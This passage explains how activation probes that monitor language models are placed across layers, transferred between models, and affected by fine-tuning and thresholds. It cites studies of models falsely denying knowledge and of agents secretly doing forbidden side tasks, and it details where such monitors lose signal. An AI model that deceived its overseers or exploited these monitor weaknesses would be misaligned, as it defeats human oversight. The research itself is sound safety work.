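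The choice of layer can greatly affect how well a probe detects lies. Al Zami and colleagues describe lies in which Llama 3.3 70B denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests had shown that it knows. An existing probe at layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained in the same way at the middle layer usually rated the lies as more deceptive, but it caught none of the lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. Its good ranking may also not come from detecting deception, because checking only whether the reply denies knowing the answer gives an AUROC of 0.916.

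### Reading several layers

A monitor that reads several layers depends less on the choice of any one layer. The six layers that Hollinsworth and colleagues use are spaced 12% of the stack apart. In an 80-layer model, every layer between 30% and 90% of the way up is therefore within about five layers of one the monitor reads. That range includes all the searched depths in the table except Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 0.28 and some of Roy and colleagues' depths.

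In their simplest version, Hollinsworth and colleagues train a separate linear probe for each layer, discard any probe with a training loss of 0.6 or more, and average the rest. Always guessing 50% would give a loss of 0.693, so the cutoff removes layers where the probe has learned almost nothing. If one such layer got through, the average would lose about a sixth of its signal, whereas a monitor that read only that layer would have no signal.

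Averaging can also reduce noise, but probably not by much. Suppose each of the six scores has noise of size 1, and any two of them have a correlation of r. The noise in the average is then

√((1 + 5r) / 6)

This is 0.41 if the errors are independent but 0.96 if their correlation, r, is 0.9. The correlation is probably high because the layers share a residual stream. Roy and colleagues found that joining the activations from several layers into one long vector raised AUROC by only 0.3 to 0.8%, while averaging the layers lowered it by 1.2 to 2.1%.

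The strongest probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting agents secretly working on a forbidden side task. Those probes combine information from many tokens as well as multiple layers, and they were trained on 163,016 transcripts, so the score doesn't show how much the extra layers helped.

A joined vector also needs more training data. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers per activation, so a linear probe needs 49,152 weights for six layers and 655,360 for all 80. McKenzie and colleagues had only about 8,000 training examples. With that few, an unrestricted probe on every layer could memorise the labels, so searching for one good layer may be safer.

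## Whether a monitor trained on one model works on another

When a monitor's owner switches to a new model, they might be able to reuse the choice of layer, the training recipe or the trained probe itself. Whether the layer carries over matters least, because the owner can correct a bad guess by searching the new model's layers.

The owner of a probe can reuse its training texts, labels and fitting method by running the texts through the new model and training a new probe on its activations. MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, lists work on hallucinations in which annotated responses from one model could train effective classifiers on other models. This matters because annotation was the expensive part. But labels that describe a model's own behaviour can be wrong for a new model, since different models get different questions wrong.

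Reusing the trained probe would save the most work, but its weights fit one model's coordinates, which other models don't share. Bakker and Louizos moved probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both models have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a probe from one runs on the other unchanged, and all three matching rules pair the same layers. Ordinary probes at a relative depth of 0.8 averaged an AUROC of 0.966 on trivia questions on their own models, but 0.480 when moved to the other model. Individual transfer results ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, as one might expect from weights that point in an arbitrary direction. Transferred probes for unsafe responses did no better, averaging 0.497.

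### Measuring angles to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos get around the problem by describing each activation through its relation to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. They use 300 anchors for trivia and mathematics and 600 for unsafe responses. Every model processes the same anchors, and the researchers save its activations. For a new input x, they then measure the angle between its activation and each anchor's:

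s(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (|u| |v|))

The list of angles replaces the activation:

r(x) = [s(h(x), h(a₁)), s(h(x), h(a₂)), …, s(h(x), h(a_k))]

An anchored probe is a linear probe trained on this list of angles. Its first weight always applies to the angle with the first anchor, whichever model produced the activations. Moving the probe to a new model requires running that model once on the anchors, with no labels.

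In the earlier example, a quarter turn took the activation (3, 4) to (−4, 3). It would also take the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so the angles between the activation and the anchors are 53.1 and 36.9 degrees in both models. Stretching some directions, or adding a constant vector to every activation, would change the angles. Anchored probes therefore work only to the extent that the two models arrange the examples alike.

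This still leaves a layer to choose in each model. The main version of the method avoids the choice by joining the activations from all L layers into one long vector before measuring any angles:

g(x) = [h₀(x), h₁(x), …, h_{L−1}(x)]

For Llama 3.1 8B, this vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. The list of angles has the same length as before, so models of different widths and depths can share a probe.

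However, the researchers don't rescale the layers before joining them, so layers with longer activations have more influence on the angle. In the simplified stream used earlier, where every layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, the upper half of the layers would supply about three quarters of the weight in a model with 32 or 80 layers.

### How much of the signal survives

Bakker and Louizos tested three kinds of task. In the trivia task, the probe reads the last token of a multiple-choice question and predicts either the option the model will choose or the correct option. In the safety task, each model writes its own responses, a separate model, Llama Guard, labels them safe or unsafe, and the probe predicts that label. In the mathematics task, the probe reads the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicts whether the final answer will be right.

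The first two tasks used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and the third used four from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model served in turn as the new one. The researchers picked whichever remaining model's probe worked best on the other remaining models, so they needed no labels from the new model.

| Probe predicts | Ordinary probe, own model | Anchored probe, own model | Anchored probe, new model | Signal kept |
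|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option the model will choose | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 99.1% |
| Correct option | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| Unsafe response | 0.926 | 0.912 | 0.850 | 85.0% |
| Correct mathematical solution | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

The last column counts only AUROC above 0.5, the score for guessing. For mathematics it is

(0.780 − 0.5) / (0.818 − 0.5) = 0.881

The moved mathematics probe also did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the new model with labels, at 0.780 against 0.779.

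The trivia results are less impressive than they look. The first row is an easy test, because a model that is about to answer "B" has to represent that choice just before the output. The second row is also easier than it sounds, because the models usually choose the correct option. On two-option questions, a probe that only read the model's choice would have an AUROC about equal to the model's accuracy. That accuracy averaged 96% on the science questions of SciQ, 87% on MMLU and 69% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The moved probes reached 0.993 on SciQ and 0.962 on MMLU. On TruthfulQA, where the model's choice and the truth differ most often, they reached only 0.731, compared with 0.891 for anchored probes on their own models.

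A monitor for wrong answers must flag exactly the cases where the model's choice differs from the truth. The mathematics task is better evidence that such a monitor can work on another model, because its labels record whether the model's own solution was right.

Bakker and Louizos also tested more directly whether models arrange the anchors alike. They hid which anchor was which in the second model and tried to match the two sets using only the distances among the anchors. They recovered 20.7% of 600 identities, compared with 0.16% by chance. With this partly wrong matching, the safety probes still averaged 0.790, compared with 0.832 for the true matching and 0.548 for a random one. On one dataset, recovery was 46.8% within a family but 5.3% between families, so models in the same family share the arrangement in finer detail.

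### Matched depths against joined layers

An anchored probe can also read a single layer. Bakker and Louizos tried this by reading both models at the same relative depth and choosing that depth on the models for which they had labels. This table compares the result with joining all the layers:

| Task | Same relative depth | All layers joined |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, BeaverTails prompts | 0.864 | 0.864 |
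| Unsafe responses, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.820 | 0.836 |
| Mathematics, after 64 tokens | 0.783 | 0.749 |
| Mathematics, after 128 tokens | 0.785 | 0.780 |
| Mathematics, after 256 tokens | 0.784 | 0.767 |

Bakker and Louizos recommend joining the layers because it needs no depth search and the single-layer probes were not consistently better. That is reasonable, but the table also shows that a relative depth chosen on some models worked well on others, and for mathematics it worked better than the joined layers at all three points. Fixing the depth at 0.8 in advance reduced performance only slightly on the safety task, where the scores were 0.851 and 0.804.

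This is only weak support for the same-fraction rule, because the six models in the safety task all have between 28 and 36 layers. The same-fraction rule maps layer 22 of 28 to layer 28 of 36, while the same-distance rule maps it to layer 30, and a probe would probably work about equally well at either. The comparison doesn't include the other two rules.

### From 1 billion to 70 billion parameters

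A larger gap in depth separates the Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, which have 16, 32 and 80 layers. Bakker and Louizos moved joined-layer probes for the correct option on MMLU between them:

| Trained on | Used on 1B | Used on 8B | Used on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The probe trained on the smallest model did almost as well on the largest model as a probe trained on the largest model itself. A model's owner could therefore develop this kind of monitor on a small model, with less compute. Probes trained on the largest model did no better than guessing when applied to the smallest.

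The 1B probe did much better on the 70B model than on the 1B model, probably because it mainly detects which option a model ranks highest, and the larger model's top option is more often correct. Bakker and Louizos similarly suggest that larger models keep the features a small-model probe uses, while large-model probes rely on distinctions that the small model lacks or encodes differently. Across 36 combinations of model and trivia dataset, a model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.976 with how well probes from other models worked on it. That pattern may reflect the label more than the models' internal arrangement.

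### Failures that are hard to foresee

Llama 3.2 3B answered only 55.8% of the two-option TruthfulQA questions correctly. Probes trained on the other five models averaged 0.464 on it, but a probe trained on its own activations worked well, so those activations contained the information that the other probes failed to detect.

On gpt-oss-20B, a much more capable model, the moved mathematics probe also did worse than one trained there, scoring 0.524 against 0.787. Trivia probes moved to gpt-oss-20B without difficulty. Bakker and Louizos suggest that routing tokens to different experts may be responsible, since gpt-oss-20B was the only mixture-of-experts model in the mathematics test, but they can't separate this from other differences. Another possible cause is that gpt-oss-20B reasons before it answers, so its first 128 tokens may be a different kind of text.

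Probes can also transfer well in one direction and poorly in the other. On BeaverTails prompts, a safety probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.829 on Mistral 7B, but one trained on Mistral scored 0.429 on Llama. Averaged over both safety datasets, Mistral's probes did worst on other models (0.664), although other models' probes worked well on Mistral (0.844).

Bakker and Louizos tested whether such failures can be predicted from how similarly two models arrange their anchors. They found that this similarity had a correlation of only 0.146 with AUROC, too weak to distinguish from zero. General similarity between models, which most comparisons of layers measure, is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular monitor will work.

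### Translating one model's activations into another's

The alternative to shared angles is to learn a translation between the two models. Sudakov and colleagues used their learned layer map this way. They trained a hallucination probe at each layer of one model, kept the best, and applied it to a second model's activations after translating them into the first model's coordinates. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

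| Translation | Models of similar size | Probe from the smaller model | Probe from the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned layer map | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Same relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Same distance from the output | 0.647 | 0.634 | Not tested |
| Same relative depth, separate linear map per layer | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |

Pairing layers by relative depth is a simple rule that works well, and the learned map improves on it by 0.004 to 0.037. The last row pairs layers the same way but uses an older method of translating between them, and its scores are lower by more than that in every column. How the translation handles coordinates therefore matters more than the choice among the better layer maps. All the scores are modest, but many hallucination probes also score modestly on the models they were trained on.

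Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used a simpler translation between models of the same family:

activation in model B ≈ P × activation in model A + b

The matrix P and the vector b were fitted on ordinary internet text, as was a second map in the opposite direction. Averaged over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia 70M was about as accurate on translated activations from Pythia 160M as a probe trained on Pythia 160M itself.

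Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the smaller model and looked for the most similar layer in the larger one, so their choices are also a small test of the matching rules:

| Models | Layer in the smaller | Layer chosen in the larger | Same index | Same fraction | Same distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3 of 6 | 4 of 12 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 6 of 12 | 10 of 24 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
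| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 20 of 26 | 33 of 42 | 20 | 32.3 | 36 |

The same-fraction rule comes closest for GPT-2 and Gemma, and the same-index rule comes closest for Pythia. Using the same relative depth in Pythia would have meant reading a layer two places too high, but the translation might well have worked anyway.

### Why a linear translation might be enough

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a reason to expect linear translations to work, at least at the top of the stack. Suppose two models assign identical scores to every token on every input. If h and h′ are the vectors that enter their output matrices W and W′, then

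W′h′ = Wh

Provided that the columns of W′ are independent, we can solve for h′:

h′ = (W′ᵀW′)⁻¹ W′ᵀW h

The two vectors must therefore be related by a fixed linear map. Such a map can stretch vectors as well as rotate them, which can change the angles between them, so a learned translation could work where a method based on angles to anchors would not. Real models' outputs agree only roughly, and Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version of the result for that case. The argument doesn't extend to the middle layers, which many monitors read.

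A probe also uses only a small part of the activation, so the translation only has to preserve that part. Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5 7B and stacked their weights into a matrix. Directions that this matrix sends to zero don't affect any of the probes, so they had to translate at most 11 directions instead of thousands. They fitted the translation on unlabeled texts that both models had processed. The control in the last column is a model with random weights.

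| Probe | Qwen2.5 7B (trained here) | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

For toxicity and sentiment, the translated probes matched or beat probes trained on 500 labelled examples from the new model. When Lee and Kondor used the translated probes' scores to pick one of eight responses sampled from Mistral, the share of harmful requests the model complied with fell from 73.8% to 58.4%.

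Lee and Kondor argue that limiting the translation to these directions also gives a useful warning. In a second experiment, the direction of a probe for privacy violations lay almost entirely outside those that the other probes used. On Mistral, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677 with the limited translation and 0.929 with a translation of the whole activation. Lee and Kondor count cases like this as a danger of the full translation, because nothing indicated beforehand that it would work. But an owner who relied on the warning would have discarded a good monitor. A probe can also fail without the warning, since the jailbreak probe was one of the original 11 and still dropped to 0.669.

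Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, share most of the detector between models instead. They arrange a model's activations in a grid of layers and tokens and process it like an image. According to Bakker and Louizos, each language model has its own linear adapter, and the rest of the detector is shared and trained on labelled activations from several models. A new model therefore needs a new adapter but not a new detector.

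### Updates to the same model

A monitor may stop working even on the model it was trained on if that model is updated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then altered the models in twelve ways without retraining the probes. Some changes quantized the model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory. The others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

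Quantization lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases, compared with 43% for LoRA and 54% for QLoRA. The layers are the same before and after an update, so mismatched depth can't be the cause. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the lost AUROC, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the information to different directions without destroying it. Realigning the activations, again without labels, repaired all 111 failures on which Duan tested repairs.

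The damage also depended on the monitor. Across all updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, while probes that separate unsafe requests from similar but harmless ones lost that much in 8%. Bakker and Louizos repeated the test of the more robust monitor with the same prompts but different fine-tuning data, and found ordinary probes less stable, with average losses between 0.048 and 0.098 over two Qwen2.5 models.

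Anchored probes that combined six layers lost at most 0.012 on the 7B model and 0.042 on the 3B model. Combining layers may matter more than anchoring, because on the 7B model, anchored probes that read one layer lost more than ordinary probes. Training ordinary probes on the same six layers combined would help settle this.

### Thresholds, recall and rare harms

AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks cases. A monitor in use also needs a threshold, and one set on an old model may not suit a new one. If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC stays the same but false alarms increase. Bakker and Louizos found a related problem when they replaced their linear probes with small neural networks. On a new model, the networks averaged only 0.577 on BeaverTails because that model's angles had a different typical size and spread. Rescaling the angles with the new model's own anchors raised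 the average to 0.765.

The owner can set a new threshold without labels if harm is rare, by choosing the score that flags, say, 1% of ordinary traffic. Finding out how much harm the monitor then catches requires harmful examples from the new model. A good AUROC is no substitute, as these results for anchored probes show:

| Task | AUROC, own model | AUROC, new model | Recall, own model | Recall, new model |
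|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 82.0% | 63.5% |
| Unsafe responses, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| Correct mathematical solutions | 0.818 | 0.780 | 49.1% | 38.7% |

Recall here is the share of positive cases that the probe catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the others. Suppose a model writes 10,000 responses and 100 are unsafe. The moved BeaverTails probe would catch about 64 of them and raise 990 false alarms. Most owners would want far fewer false alarms, but Duan found that recall at stricter settings is easily lost when a model is updated. For harmful requests, the median loss was only 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points in recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

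Safer models make this check harder because they give fewer unsafe responses to test on. Only 1.0% of OLMo 3 7B's responses to the BeaverTails prompts were unsafe, or about two in a test set of 200, and one of the three test sets had none. For gpt-oss-20B, the moved probe's AUROC was 0.575 with a standard error of 0.126, so the probe could be anywhere from useless to fairly good. An owner would need to collect many more responses or use prompts that produce unsafe responses more often.

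### Deception

None of the main results from these transfer experiments concerns deception. The successes with toxicity and sentiment are a poor guide to whether a deception monitor would transfer, because toxicity and sentiment are properties of a text that both models read. Deception depends on what the model itself knows and does. So do the correctness of a solution and the safety of a response, and monitors for those two lost more of their signal in some transfers.

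A deception probe could also appear to carry over to another model when it is only detecting an instruction in the system prompt, because it could then work on any model given the same prompt. A convincing test would give both models the same prompts, chosen so that one model lies and the other tells the truth. A probe that had carried over would flag only the model that lies.
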